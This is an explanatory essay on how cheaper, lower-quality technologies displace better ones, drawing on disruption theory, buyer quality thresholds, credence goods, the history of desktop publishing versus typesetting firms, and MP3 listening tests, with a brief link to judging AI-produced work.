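# Good-enough technology: how cheaper, lower-quality tools displace better ones, and what this means for judging AI output

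## What makes a technology good enough

A good-enough technology does a job less well than the best tool available, but well enough for a particular buyer, who chooses it because it costs less or is easier to use. In printing, recorded music, translation and steelmaking, specialists judged a newcomer inferior to the best existing work, and some buyers chose it anyway. Sometimes the inferior tool improved and took most of the market. In other cases the specialists were right to doubt it, and the tool stayed marginal or disappointed the people who adopted it. Professionals and customers now disagree in the same way about the text, pictures and translations that artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce, which professionals often fault and customers often accept.

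A buyer and a specialist can agree on every fact about two tools and still choose differently, because they apply different standards. The specialist applies an expert standard, the quality that a trained practitioner demands, which the best work in the field usually sets. The person paying applies a buyer's standard, the lowest quality he or she will accept. Some buyers also do not notice the difference between the tools, and some specialists are defending their livelihoods, but the two can disagree even when neither is true.

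Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School gave the best-known account of how a lower-quality technology can displace a better one. *The Opportunity and Threat of Disruptive Technologies* (Christensen, 2002) defines a disruptive technology as one that at first performs worse than the established technology but typically offers more flexibility, more convenience or a lower price. Producers nearly always improve their products faster than customers can use the improvements. A tool that starts out too weak for the main market can therefore become good enough for it, while established firms, pursuing the customers who pay most, go beyond what ordinary customers need. Christensen's example is the personal computer. In the mid-1980s, typists had to stop and wait for the processor to catch up with them, but by 2001 Intel's processors were far more powerful than most business users could use.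 The theory grew out of a study of disk drives, and later researchers have disputed how well it holds elsewhere.

Christensen's diagram uses a single line, rising over time, to show what the median customer can use. Some customers above the line are never satisfied with the best product on sale, and some below it are content with very little. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* uses the same line but notes that needs form a distribution. Considering that distribution helps explain why the median customer and a demanding one choose different tools, and when one tool can win over both.

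### What a buyer will accept and what a buyer will pay

In *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution* (2001), the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal model buyers who differ in the minimum quality they will accept and the maximum price they will pay.

A buyer's functional threshold is the lowest quality they will accept, however low the price. A product below it is "junk" to that buyer. A machinist who drills high-precision parts has no use for even a very cheap drill press with loose tolerances, because the press cannot do the work. The task sets the threshold in that case, but customers and regulators can set it too. A manufacturer that supplies the luxury market needs finer materials than one that supplies the economy market, and regulators in California required cleaner power stations than those in North Dakota did.

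Adner and Levinthal define the net utility threshold as the most a buyer will pay for a product that just meets the functional threshold. This can differ widely between two buyers with identical requirements. A skilled programmer gets more out of a computer than a beginner does, and a firm with many customers can spread the cost of a machine over more sales. A firm that already owns a substitute will pay only for the improvement over what it has.

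The buyers who pay most for a new technology are not always the most demanding, though in settled markets they generally are. The first buyers of xerography, the dry copying process behind Xerox machines, were firms that made master plates for offset printing. They could fit an awkward machine into a specialised routine, and they benefited from it while other potential customers still found it too complex and unreliable. So the early buyers of a crude product need not be people who cannot afford better. Its maker may do best with buyers who have money to spend and don't need much from the product in the area where it is weak.

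A product is good enough only for a particular buyer and a particular use, when its performance is above that buyer's functional threshold for that use.

Above the threshold, buyers still prefer better quality, but each further improvement is worth less to them than the one before. Given two products at the same price, they will take the better one, so competing firms have to keep improving even when the improvements no longer raise the price they can charge. Adner and Levinthal point to personal computers, whose power more than quadrupled between 1992 and 1996 while the average price stayed at around $2,000. The steady price alone is weak evidence about what buyers wanted, since cheaper components would have let makers add power at no extra cost. Stronger evidence is that the average price dropped after 1997, when makers introduced desktop computers at $1,000. This suggests that many people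 had been buying more computer than they cared to pay for.

Christensen uses the term "performance oversupply" for quality beyond what buyers need, for which they will pay little extra. In *Performance Provided, Market Demand, and the Product Life Cycle*, a chapter of *The Innovator's Dilemma*, he argues that this oversupply lets a disruptive technology enter an established market from below.

### A newsletter and a magazine

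An example with invented figures shows how the two limits work together. A newsletter and a magazine both need printed pages. Quality here means resolution, measured in dots per inch, the number of separate dots a machine can print along an inch of paper. The newsletter's functional threshold is 200 dots per inch, and a page that just meets it is worth $6 to the editor. The magazine's threshold is 600 dots per inch, and a page that just meets it is worth $30. For both, each doubling of resolution beyond the threshold adds $2 to the page's value.

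Call the buyer's threshold T and the worth of a barely acceptable page W. For a page of quality Q at price P, the buyer's net gain is:

gain = W + 2 × log₂(Q ÷ T) − P, when Q is at least T

When Q is below T, the page is worth nothing and the buyer declines it at any price. Above T, the logarithm means that each doubling of Q adds the same value, so each extra dot is worth less than the one before. Going from 200 to 400 dots adds $2 to the value of the newsletter's page. The next $2 takes another 400 dots, and the $2 after that takes 800.

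A typesetter prints 1,270 dots per inch and costs $10 a page. A coarser printer costs $1 a page, and its makers improve it from 300 dots per inch to 600.

| Buyer | Gain from the typesetter ($10) | Gain from the printer at 300 dots ($1) | Gain from the printer at 600 dots ($1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | $1.33 | $6.17 | $8.17 |
| Magazine | $22.16 | Unusable | $29.00 |

Before the 300-dot printer exists, the newsletter buys typesetting, which is barely worth the price. Nearly half of the typeset page's value to the editor comes from sharpness beyond the threshold, which nobody at the newsletter would have asked for at $10. When the printer appears, the newsletter switches at once.

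The magazine would stay with the typesetter even if the printer were free, because the printer's pages are not sharp enough for it to use. Once the printer reaches 600 dots per inch, the magazine gains $29 a page from it, compared with about $22 from the typesetter, so it switches too. Its editor knows the typesetter is still the better machine, but the extra sharpness is worth only $2.16 a page to the magazine and costs $9.

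This is why price matters more once quality passes what buyers need. While only the typesetter clears the magazine's threshold, the magazine must use it to get the $30, so the typesetter's owner could charge up to about $32 a page. Once both machines clear the threshold, the magazine gets its $30 either way, and the choice depends on whether the typesetter's extra resolution is worth its higher price. To keep the magazine's business, the owner would have to cut the price to about $3.16. Building a finer machine would hardly help, because at $2 a doubling, it would take four and a half doublings beyond 600 dots, or nearly 13,600 dots per inch, to justify a $9 premium.

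This all depends on valuing each doubling of resolution at $2. An art-book publisher with the same 600-dot threshold who valued each doubling at $10 would find the typesetter's extra resolution worth about $10.80 and would keep paying for it. Such customers are at the top of the market, and a specialist who works mainly for them will see little sign that anything has changed.

### When a tool crosses from one group to another

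In 2002 Adner extended this analysis to ask when a tool built for one group of buyers will come to serve another, and used two terms to describe how the groups are related.

Preference overlap is the degree to which an improvement that one group values is also valuable to the other. Newsletter and magazine publishers both care about resolution, so a printer maker who improves it for newsletters also gets closer to meeting magazine publishers' needs, perhaps without intending to. If newsletter publishers had wanted only quieter machines, the printer could have improved for decades without competing with the typesetter.

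Preference symmetry is the degree to which that overlap runs equally in both directions. Suppose newsletters want sharper pages and a machine that fits in their own office, while magazines want only sharpness. As the printer's maker improves its product for newsletters, magazines can use it too. The typesetter's maker serves magazines by producing ever finer type, but on a machine too big for newsletter offices. The newcomer can therefore enter the established firm's market but not the other way around, and this asymmetry leads to disruption. If the overlap is strong and symmetric, each maker can enter the other's market and their products become similar. If there is little overlap, the two markets stay separate.

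Christensen's account of the steel industry shows cheaper producers meeting one quality threshold after another. Mini-mills melt scrap in electric furnaces and can make steel of a given quality for 20% less than the large integrated mills. In the mid-1960s their steel was poor, and only buyers of concrete reinforcing bar, whose specifications were loose, would take it. By about 1975 the mini-mills had driven the integrated mills out of that market, and by 1984 they had done the same in angle iron. In the early 1980s they could not roll structural beams to specification, but they learned to, and the two big American producers left that market in the 1990s. Beam buyers rejected mini-mill steel until it met their specifications, then bought it because it was cheaper, so nobody had to lower a standard. As the newsletter example would predict, when the last high-cost mill left the market for reinforcing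 bar, the remaining sellers all met the threshold at similar cost, and the price fell by 20%.

### Why specialists and buyers can both be right

A typographer who calls a page printed at 300 dots per inch unfit for print and a newsletter editor who calls it fine may both be right, because they have different uses in mind. The typographer is wrong only to apply a magazine's standard to everyone, while the editor is wrong to assume that a page good enough for a newsletter will be good enough for the next use.

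Makers and buyers may also judge a technology by different attributes. In the early 1950s transistors could not handle the power that the radios of the day required. Every maker of vacuum tubes saw the transistor coming and worked on it in the laboratory, but they all treated it as a component that they had to make strong enough for the existing market. The transistor's first use was in a small hearing aid in 1953, where the same properties that ruled it out of large radios were an advantage. In 1955 Sony put it in a pocket radio of low quality. The tube makers were right that the transistor lacked power, but this did not matter to the teenagers who bought the radio to listen to Elvis Presley out of their parents' earshot.

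Without the pocket radio, those teenagers would have had no radio. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, call cases like this, where the first customers would otherwise have gone without, new-market disruptions. They separate them from low-end disruptions, as in steel, where a newcomer takes the least demanding customers from an established product. Specialists naturally compare a new tool with the best work in the field, but that comparison is irrelevant to a person who would otherwise have nothing.

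So far the buyer has known what they were getting, as the newsletter's editor does after looking at the page. Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of search goods, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of experience goods, which the buyer can judge only after trying them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. A medical reading is a credence good because a patient who hears that a scan is clear usually has no means of checking.

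Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, trace the difficulty to buyers not knowing what they need. A driver whose car runs again knows that the fault is gone, but not whether a small adjustment would have fixed it as well as the new engine did. The seller can exploit this by doing too little, doing too much, or doing a small job and charging for a large one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than physicians and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. This is what one would expect if informed patients turn down surgery that others accept, but doctors' families may also differ from other people in health, so the figure does not isolate the effect of knowledge.

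A buyer's acceptance is weak evidence that a product is good enough when the buyer cannot judge its quality, as with credence goods. An editor can see ragged letters and reject the page, so the editor's acceptance is good evidence that the page clears the threshold. Patients cannot see a missed fracture, so they may go on choosing a cheaper X-ray reading service that misses more of them, and be satisfied, although its quality is below what they would insist on if they could see it. In such markets, somebody with training has to check the work. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, places AI advice in this class because the consumer cannot adequately evaluate the system's expertise.

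The specialist's word is not a sufficient guide either, because the specialist is often the seller. In an ordinary market, buyers won't pay much for quality they can see they don't need. In a credence market, where buyers can't tell how much quality they need, they may pay full price for performance oversupply, as patients do when they have unnecessary surgery.

Several institutions narrow the gap. Warranties and medical negligence law discourage doing too little, and separating doctors from pharmacies removes a motive to prescribe too much. Regulators can also make a specialist's minimum part of the buyer's functional threshold, as they did for California's power stations, so that a cheaper tool below that minimum has no market there.

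## Laser printers and desktop publishing

Unlike a medical reading, a printed page can be judged by looking at it. When Apple Computer introduced the LaserWriter, a $7,000 office printer, in January 1985, typesetters pointed out that its letters were coarser than theirs, and anyone comparing the pages could see the difference. Over the next two decades, desktop publishing, in which one person writes, lays out and prints pages with a personal computer, still took most of the typesetters' work. Some customers were content with the coarse pages, while others kept paying for sharp ones but no longer needed a typesetter to get them.

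### Typesetting before 1985

Until the 1980s, typesetting was a separate trade from design and printing. Firms called typesetting services supplied type to printers, publishers and advertising agencies, at first in metal and later by phototypesetting, which uses light to put letters on photographic paper or film. An operator typed the text and codes for its typeface and size at a keyboard, which produced a punched-paper or magnetic tape. According to the careers publisher Vault, the tape carried instructions for which letters the machine should project and where.

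Designers depended on specialist typesetting firms to translate their work into print, according to CreativePro's *More Print Than Not*, and this took several rounds. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, describes how a designer drew a layout and sent it to typesetters, who returned pasted-up pages. The designer marked changes on those pages and sent them back for the typesetters to redo.

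Few customers could have done their own typesetting, because typesetting machines were expensive. *Desktop Publishing* (1986), a buyer's guide, lists Linotype's machines at $29,950 to $59,000. Most such machines printed at 1,000 to 2,500 dots per inch.

People who could not justify a typesetter's bill used much cruder tools. In *Notes on the Printed Letter*, an article for a Macintosh user group's newsletter, the typesetter Norm Mayell (1985) put phototypesetting at 3,000 dots per inch and the ImageWriter, Apple's earlier printer, at 72 to 120. He added that word processors gave no control over letter size or line spacing. In the graphic arts trade, he wrote, "word processing" had come to mean "uniform and boring looking copy".

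### The Macintosh, PageMaker, PostScript and the LaserWriter

The idea of composing a whole page on a screen is older than the Macintosh. Xerox researchers in Palo Alto built an experimental computer for it in 1973, and in 1981 Xerox announced a commercial descendant, the Star. Seybold (1987) explains in *The Desktop-Publishing Phenomenon* that the Star failed because it was too expensive, Xerox marketed it badly, and the unit that ran its printing cost $30,000. Apple's first attempt, the $10,000 Lisa, had a fine screen but only a dot-matrix printer.

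The system that succeeded had four parts. The Macintosh, which Apple launched in January 1984, showed a page on screen much as it would look on paper. PageMaker, a program from Aldus, let the user arrange text and pictures on that page with a mouse. The computer described the page to the printer in PostScript, a language from a new company, Adobe Systems. The LaserWriter printed the result at 300 dots per inch. Paul Brainerd, the president of Aldus, coined the phrase "desktop publishing" for the combination.

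PostScript, a programming language, was the least visible of the four and did the most to threaten typesetters. *Adobe Systems and the Postscript Language* (Markoff and Robinson, 1985) explains how it worked. The Macintosh sent the printer a short program, and a processor inside the printer ran it to work out which dots to print. Earlier systems had needed a hand-made pattern of dots for every typeface at every size. PostScript described each letter as an outline of mathematical curves, which the printer could scale to any size and fill in.

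PostScript could reduce the data a computer had to send to the printer. A letter-size page at 300 dots per inch has 2,550 by 3,300 dots, or about 8.4 million, so sending every dot takes roughly a megabyte. A page of 3,000 characters takes about 3 kilobytes as plain text, and Markoff and Robinson reported that the PostScript version could, in favourable cases, be only 10 percent bigger.

The same PostScript file could also be used on different printers. It describes shapes and positions, and each machine calculates its own dots from them. A grid of dots, by contrast, suits only one resolution, because a page that needs 8.4 million dots at 300 dots per inch needs about 151 million on a typesetting machine with 1,270 dots per inch. A user could therefore check a page on the LaserWriter and send the same file to a typesetting machine. The page would come out with the same layout and look "only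 much better", as Pearson's *Laying the Foundation* puts it.

This mattered to publishers only if somebody built a typesetting machine that could run PostScript. CreativePro's *Laying the Foundation*, from Pamela Pfiffner's history of Adobe, reports that Adobe first approached Compugraphic, the largest typesetting company in the United States, which wanted complete control over PostScript as well as over its own typefaces. Adobe refused and went to Linotype, a firm with a century's experience in metal type. Linotype licensed its Times and Helvetica typefaces to Adobe and Apple and agreed to develop a PostScript typesetter, although the language could undermine its own business. By 1986 Linotype sold a machine that printed PostScript files at 1,270 dots per inch for $29,950 and a 2,540-dot model for $57,900.

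Most customers had no need to buy either. Frank Romano, a historian of typesetting, sat near the owners of a chain of copy shops at the launch of desktop publishing in spring 1985. In a 2011 article for the trade site WhatTheyThink, he recalled that they pictured designers making their own pages, checking them on a laser printer, and sending a disk out for high-resolution printing. Shops that printed other people's files this way became known as service bureaus.

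### Objections to 300 dots

Specialists doubted the 300-dot-per-inch printer before Apple had one to sell. Adobe had been tuning PostScript for high-resolution machines. People in the field regarded printers like the LaserWriter as proof printers, good enough for checking a page before the real machine printed it. They assumed that type would look terrible on such printers. According to CreativePro, Apple's Steve Jobs told Adobe that the laser printer was now the only output device that mattered.

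Mayell reviewed the result in June 1985, five months after the launch. He thought Helvetica, a plain typeface without serifs (the small strokes that finish a letter), looked "marvelous." Times Roman, which has serifs, had visible steps on its curves and angles, and he expected the same problem with many other fine typefaces. Large headline type did not look typeset either. He admitted that he was judging as a professional in the phototypesetting business.

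Mayell, a working typesetter, recognized different functional thresholds for different uses. He wrote that letters and memos looked fine from an ordinary office printer and that user-group newsletters were best in the rough style of the ImageWriter. For work that affected a business's image, such as an advertisement, typesetting was "the only way to go". He also described a man who had printed a document on a copy shop's LaserWriter for $1.50 and made 100 photocopies for $6.00, which Mayell called a fantastic way to get the typeset look inexpensively.

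The same article quotes the February 1985 issue of *Macworld*, which reported that some people expected the need for phototypesetting services to shrink as printers improved, while others expected typesetters to become more specialised. *Macworld* added that even "the laser printers of tomorrow" would not reach the 2,500 to 5,000 dots per inch of phototypesetting machines. That forecast held for at least the next eight years, but the higher resolution did little to protect typesetting firms, because PostScript let customers with cheap printers use the expensive machines as well.

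In May 1987, John Seybold, who had worked on computer typesetting since 1963, wrote that a desktop publishing system needed a printer with at least 200 dots per inch, and that he would have preferred to say 300. He thought anything less could not handle graphics beyond a few bar charts or produce publishable type. The LaserWriter printed at 300 dots per inch. Seybold described no test behind his preferred minimum, and he may have taken it from the LaserWriter, which had just created the field. Still, his standard shows that someone with his experience could accept the machine as a publishing tool. He expected many users to stop at laser-printed pages and others to treat them as proofs for a true typesetter.

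Users reached similar conclusions. In Dahlin and Robinson's *desktop publishing; mss. software* (1990), an exchange on an academic mailing list, Eric Dahlin of the University of California, Santa Barbara, called 300 dots per inch "far short" of a typesetter's 1,200 to 2,400 but "quite satisfactory" for many purposes. He did not think scanned photographs came out well enough, and said many people still added them by traditional methods.

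### Hyphenation, kerning and untrained users

Critics also complained about hyphenation and letter spacing, which don't depend on the printer's resolution. A line of type looks even only if the program breaks long words sensibly and spaces the letters well. Kerning adjusts the space between particular pairs of letters, for example by closing the gap between a capital A and a V. Seybold noted that PageMaker had only recently gained automatic hyphenation and that many software developers had never heard of kerning.

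Seybold also objected to programs that measured letter widths too crudely. Typesetters measure these widths in fractions of an em, a unit equal to the type size, and he wanted steps no larger than 1/18 of an em. For 6-point type, which is very small, that is 1/216 of an inch. A LaserWriter could place a dot to within 1/300 of an inch, so the uneven spacing that annoyed him came from the software, and a better program could fix it on the same printer.

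The third source of bad pages was the people making them. By one account in Print & Promo's *A Profile in Print*, secretaries and bookkeepers began preparing artwork with no training in design or the software, and printers spent hundreds of unpaid hours helping to fix it. Many printers then hired their own design staff and charged for the time. Butler Cox's *Desktop Publishing* (1987), a consultancy's report for corporate managers, concluded that caution was justified for similar reasons, since poor implementation often brought few benefits and sometimes none.

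In *The craft of digital type* (1990), an assessment for the design magazine *Eye*, Andy Benedek observed that critics had often dismissed desktop systems as inadequate when the real problems were "lack of skill and reliance on defaults". Page-layout programs came with preset spacing so that beginners could get a result quickly, and beginners left it alone. Benedek thought that good typesetting had always taken great skill and care, and that the Macintosh had changed little about that. He also found faults in the software. It aligned margins mechanically instead of by eye, and only two programs could hang punctuation outside the edge of a column, as a careful compositor would.

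### How the tools improved

At 300 dots per inch, rounding makes the strokes of small type uneven. If the upright strokes of a letter should be 0.84 of a point thick (a point is 1/72 of an inch), each should be 3.5 dots wide. The printer cannot print half a dot, so one stroke may come out 3 dots wide and its neighbour 4, which is a third thicker. On a 1,270-dot typesetter the same stroke is nearly 15 dots wide, and an error of one dot changes it by about 7 percent.

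During 1984, Adobe's engineers worked on improving how type printed on laser printers. In early trials, type came out so heavy that one expert mistook the regular weight of the typeface Souvenir for the bold. The engineers found a way to keep the thickness of strokes in proportion at any resolution. They also developed hints, instructions that adjust a letter's shape to fit the printer's grid so that matching strokes get the same number of dots. According to Brock (2022), in *PostScript*, Adobe kept its procedures secret until co-founder John Warnock disclosed them in a 2010 lecture.

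Benedek pointed out that hints made strokes and serifs more uniform than in the original designs, so some classic typefaces lost character. One alternative was to draw new typefaces for coarse printers. *The Design Of Lucida*, by Bigelow and Holmes, starts from the fact that coarse resolution makes type harder to read. Lucida's lowercase letters are unusually tall, which puts more dots into the parts of the text that matter most to a reader, as Bigelow (2005) explains in *Notes on Lucida® designs*. In 1987 Matthew Carter designed Charter, a typeface for body text that would reproduce well on fax machines and 300-dpi printers, according to the website Practical Typography.

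The software caught up quickly. Critics attacked the first version of PageMaker because it allowed no kerning. By 1990, Benedek reported, the leading programs could adjust the space between letters in steps of a thousandth of an em, which for 10-point type is 1/7,200 of an inch, smaller than a dot on Linotype's best machine. Type makers had also begun to sell "Expert Sets" with the extra characters that metal typesetters had used, such as small capitals and properly drawn fractions.

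Better printers came last. Harrel (1993) reported in *Resolution* that shoppers could find a Hewlett-Packard printer with 600 dots per inch for less than $1,500, about a fifth of the LaserWriter's original price for twice the resolution. Doubling the dots per inch quadruples the dots per square inch, and the gain was most obvious in photographs. A laser printer imitates grey by mixing black dots with white gaps inside a small cell. A cell that holds 25 dots at 300 dots per inch holds 100 at 600, and Harrel reports that the printers could produce about 25 and 100 shades of grey respectively. He thought 300 dots per inch was plenty for word processing and spreadsheets, but for perfect text and graphics he still recommended the imagesetter (a high-resolution typesetting machine) at a local service bureau.

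### What became of the typesetting firms

Mayell had guessed that typesetting businesses would be "busier than ever before". He reasoned that people in sales or product development would not want to spend time setting type and would hire a professional. He also thought skill would matter more than equipment, so a gifted Macintosh user could be worth twice as much as someone using the most expensive typesetter.

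For a few years he was right. The Census Bureau's *Greeting Cards; Bookbinding; Printing Trade Services* (1995) shows that employment in American typesetting firms rose from 34,500 in 1985 to 38,200 in 1988. The value of their work, unadjusted for inflation, rose from $1.5 billion in 1985 to nearly $2 billion in 1990. Then the trade shrank. The table also includes figures from the Census Bureau's *1997 Economic Census*.

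| Year | Typesetting establishments | With 20 or more employees | Employees | Value of work (current dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 2,406 | 389 | 27,200 | $0.73 billion |
| 1982 | 3,075 | 415 | 33,700 | $1.24 billion |
| 1987 | 3,364 | 437 | 37,600 | $1.78 billion |
| 1992 | 2,517 | 275 | 26,100 | $1.61 billion |
| 1997 | 2,069 | not given | 27,755 | $2.35 billion |

Between 1987 and 1992 the trade lost a quarter of its establishments and nearly a third of its jobs. The number of larger shops fell by 37 percent. This figure is more reliable than the one for all establishments, because the Census Bureau notes that it classified many of the smallest firms from incomplete descriptions.

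People in the trade remember a higher peak and a faster fall than the Census Bureau recorded. Romano, in a later piece for WhatTheyThink, put the peak at more than 4,000 American typesetting services around 1990. The Census Bureau counted only establishments that had at least one paid employee and whose main business was typesetting, which may account for some of the difference. Romano wrote in a 2011 article that the number fell from 1985 to 1995 until only a few remained, but the Census Bureau still counted more than 2,000 in 1997.

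The figures for 1997 are also odd because they show fewer shops than in 1992 but more employees and much more revenue. Part of the explanation may be the Bureau's new classification, which put typesetters in one industry with platemakers, the firms that prepared printing plates. Employment among platemakers fell by more than a third in the same five years, so some firms may have changed category. Combining the two trades avoids this problem, and together they employed about 69,000 people in 1987, 65,000 in 1992 and 53,000 in 1997. Joe Webb, writing for WhatTheyThink around 2008, gives 70,000 for 1987 and 25,000 for the time he was writing. If he counted the same kinds of firm, the trades lost more jobs after 1997 than in the decade before it.

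This makes it harder to blame desktop publishing for all of the loss, because by the late 1990s publishers were moving work to the internet and printers were starting to make plates directly from computer files. Webb argues that desktop publishing did the lasting damage to the printing trades and that people blame the internet too readily, but his employment totals don't show how much each contributed. Typographers had also been losing jobs to computers before the LaserWriter could have had much effect. In November 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that the International Typographical Union, its numbers already "decimated by computerization", had voted to merge with a union of telephone workers.

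Desktop publishing also affected firms at the demanding end of the market. In a comment under Romano's later piece, Pete Masterson described managing Recorder Typesetting, a San Francisco firm that specialised in books, in 1991. Its system was among the best of its day, and the maintenance contract cost $50,000 a year, as much as seven LaserWriters at the 1985 price. The firm had resisted desktop publishing but then planned to adopt it, and Masterson showed that it could work by setting a book for the publisher Addison-Wesley on his own Macintosh. Then a client that supplied about a quarter of the firm's revenue began typesetting in-house on its own desktop equipment, and the firm closed within weeks. Masterson became a freelance book designer.

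### Designers who set their own type

Mayell's reasoning was plausible. Cheaper production can raise demand so much that a trade grows even as machines take over most of its work. The economist James Bessen gives the example of weaving in an article for the IMF (2015). Machines cut the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, by 98 percent during the nineteenth century according to his 2016 paper. Cloth became cheaper, people bought far more of it, and the number of factory weavers increased.

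Demand for designed pages probably grew in this way, but typesetters did not get the extra work. Bessen's explanation is that designers and typesetters had to pass pages back and forth. Once the page was on a screen, a designer could make a change and see it immediately, so it made sense for designers to use the software themselves. Employment fell among typesetters and rose among graphic designers. Mayell was right that customers would still hire professionals, but the professionals they hired were designers, who by then were doing the typesetting too.

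Bessen found signs of a similar shift across the American workforce between 1980 and 2013. Employment grew about 1.7 percent a year faster in occupations with average computer use than in those with none. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers more, and after accounting for this the gain was only about 0.45 percent a year. These statistical associations are consistent with Bessen's account of typesetters and designers but do not prove it, and he uses that account as an illustration without estimating it separately.

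By Webb's rough figures, American graphic design firms had about 52,000 employees in 1987, and another 4,000 people worked freelance. Around 2008 there were 73,000 employees and 90,000 freelancers, so the total had nearly tripled. The 1987 total is less reliable, because government statistics had no separate category for graphic design that year, and 4,000 freelancers seems few for a field in which many people called themselves illustrators. Some of the growth also came from the internet, which brought designers a great deal of work that never reached paper.

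Designers lost some work too. Willison (2023) quotes Janne Moren's recollection that flyers, menus, price lists and wedding invitations were many designers' main source of income until desktop publishing let unskilled people with computers do these jobs. Moren thought the field was still thriving, but that the simple work had gone for good.

The occupation named after desktop publishing is small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Desktop Publishers*, updated in August 2026, counts 4,600 desktop publishers in the United States in 2025 and projects 4,000 by 2035. Designers, web designers and editors are taking over their tasks, including page layout, and organisations are printing less. Desktop publishers earned a median of $55,290 in 2025, compared with $62,960 for graphic designers.

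### Whether the best typography got worse

The marketing writer Seth Godin argues in *The smush* (Seth's Blog, 2026) that new creative technologies make the best work a little worse and the bad work much better. One of his examples is desktop publishing, which he says made garage-sale signs more legible but cannot quite replace the hand-adjusted typography of the era before.

Benedek's assessment gives the first half of this claim some support. In metal, a craftsman cut each size of a typeface separately, making small sizes sturdier and wider-set for legibility and large sizes lighter and more elegant. Computer typefaces generally lost this adjustment because they used one master drawing for every size. But phototypesetting had already lost it for the same reason, and most professional work had moved to photographic or computer setting before the LaserWriter came out. Anyone who compares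 desktop type with metal is therefore blaming the Macintosh for a loss that professionals had already accepted. A customer who wanted the finest work in 1990 could still hire a skilled compositor and print at 2,540 dots per inch.

Romano's recollection is more damaging because it concerns professionals. Designers who used to cover a typesetter's proofs with corrections "suddenly lowered their standards" when they began to set their own type. This may have been performance oversupply, since asking for corrections took little effort when someone else had to make them, and designers became less particular once the work was theirs. Or they may have lacked the typesetters' training and not known how to get the spacing right, in which case the pages got worse in ways that a careful reader could notice. Romano adds that automation in QuarkXPress and Adobe InDesign, two later layout programs, eventually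 restored much of the lost quality, so the decline may have been temporary.

The improvement in ordinary documents is easier to believe, although nobody quoted here ran a blind comparison of old and new pages. In 1984 a club secretary had a typewriter or a dot-matrix printer. Two years later the secretary could use professionally drawn typefaces for the price of a few copies. Some of the new pages were ugly. Benedek counted more than 4,000 PostScript typefaces on sale, some excellent and others with no "saving graces". Still, buyers seem to have come to expect more. In 1985 Mayell thought the best choice for a user-group newsletter was the ImageWriter, which printed at most 120 dots per inch. In 1993 Harrel advised that newsletters "should look as slick as possible" and recommended 600 dots per inch.

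## MP3 and compressed music

Researchers can measure a functional threshold for compressed music in a laboratory. They play a listener a few seconds of a recording at several levels of quality, without saying which is which, and note the level at which the listener stops preferring the original. MP3, the format in which many people first downloaded music, discards some of the sound on a compact disc (CD) to make a much smaller file. Whoever makes the file chooses how much to discard.

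A CD stores 44,100 measurements of the sound wave every second for each of its two stereo channels. Each measurement takes 16 bits, so the total is about 1,411 kilobits a second. A typical early MP3 used 128 kilobits a second, about one eleventh as much, which shrank a four-minute song from about 42 megabytes to less than 4.

### How MP3 hides its errors

At 128 kilobits a second, a coder has only about 1.5 bits for each measurement. Rounding every measurement that coarsely would add enough noise to drown out the music. MP3 avoids this by using masking, the tendency of a loud sound to hide softer sounds close to it in pitch or time. Herre, Quackenbush and colleagues (2025) explain in *Perceptual Audio Coding* that a loud sound hides more of the sounds above it in pitch than below it. Noisy sounds hide more than pure tones do.

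In *MP3 and AAC explained* (1999), Karlheinz Brandenburg, who helped develop MP3 at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, described how the format compresses music. The encoder, the program that makes the file, splits each short stretch of music into as many as 576 narrow frequency bands. For each region of pitch, it estimates the masking threshold, the loudness below which a listener would not notice an added sound. It then rounds the values in each band as coarsely as it can while keeping the rounding error below that threshold.

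In an invented example, the music in one band has a loudness of 70 decibels and hides any sound in that band below 50. The rounding error must then be 20 decibels quieter than the music to go unheard. Each bit of precision lowers the error by about 6 decibels, so three or four bits are enough, while a CD uses 16. If a neighbouring band holds only a faint sound that the loud one hides completely, the encoder can leave it out.

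When the bit rate is too low for the music, some of the error rises above the threshold and people can hear it. Brandenburg lists the typical faults. High frequencies disappear, or the sound turns rough because the error changes about every 20 milliseconds. A sharp attack such as a castanet click can also produce a "pre-echo", which is noise that starts before the click because the encoder spreads its error across a whole stretch of sound.

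Two MP3 files with the same bit rate can sound quite different because the standard fixes the file format and how players decode it, but not how encoders create the files. Better encoders could therefore make new files sound better on existing players. Brandenburg warned that encoders based on the standards committee's public sample code usually produced bad sound. He put the format's most efficient point at around 128 kilobits a second, with quality falling quickly below that rate and improving only slowly far above it.

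### Where trained listeners stopped hearing a difference

Pras, Zimmerman and colleagues ran the most detailed of the listening tests for *Subjective evaluation of mp3 compression for different musical genres* (2009). They recruited 13 musicians and sound engineers with an average of six years' studio experience. They encoded five short excerpts, from metal to Handel, at 96, 128, 192, 256 and 320 kilobits a second, which made six versions of each excerpt with the CD original. Each listener heard every possible pair of versions of each excerpt twice, and neither the listener nor the person running the test knew which version was which. Listeners could replay a pair as often as they liked before choosing the version they preferred.

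The listeners chose the CD significantly more often than the MP3 at every rate up to 192 kilobits a second. At 256 and 320 they showed no significant preference. For these listeners, the threshold at which the MP3 became good enough therefore lay between 192 and 256 kilobits a second, or 14 to 18 percent of the CD's data.

That estimate is rougher than it looks because each comparison rests on only 130 judgements. Guessing alone would produce a split of 55 to 45 or wider about a quarter of the time, so the test could easily have missed a slight preference at 256 kilobits. The researchers also counted any preference above 54 percent as significant, but the usual cut-off for 130 judgements would be nearer 58 percent, so a result just above 54 percent would be weak evidence. Two of the 13 listeners co-wrote the paper, although the blinding limits how much that could have affected the results.

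The threshold also varied with the listener and the music. Sound engineers picked out the CD more reliably than musicians, and both groups found compression easier to hear in pop and metal than in orchestral music and opera. One drummer did much better on the excerpt with clear hi-hat beats than on the others. Pras and colleagues compared their results with two earlier tests that used some of the same excerpts. Salimpoor found that average listeners could tell only the 96-kilobit version from the CD, while Sutherland found that sound engineers with more than ten years' experience preferred the CD even to MP3s at 320 kilobits, the highest rate the format allows.

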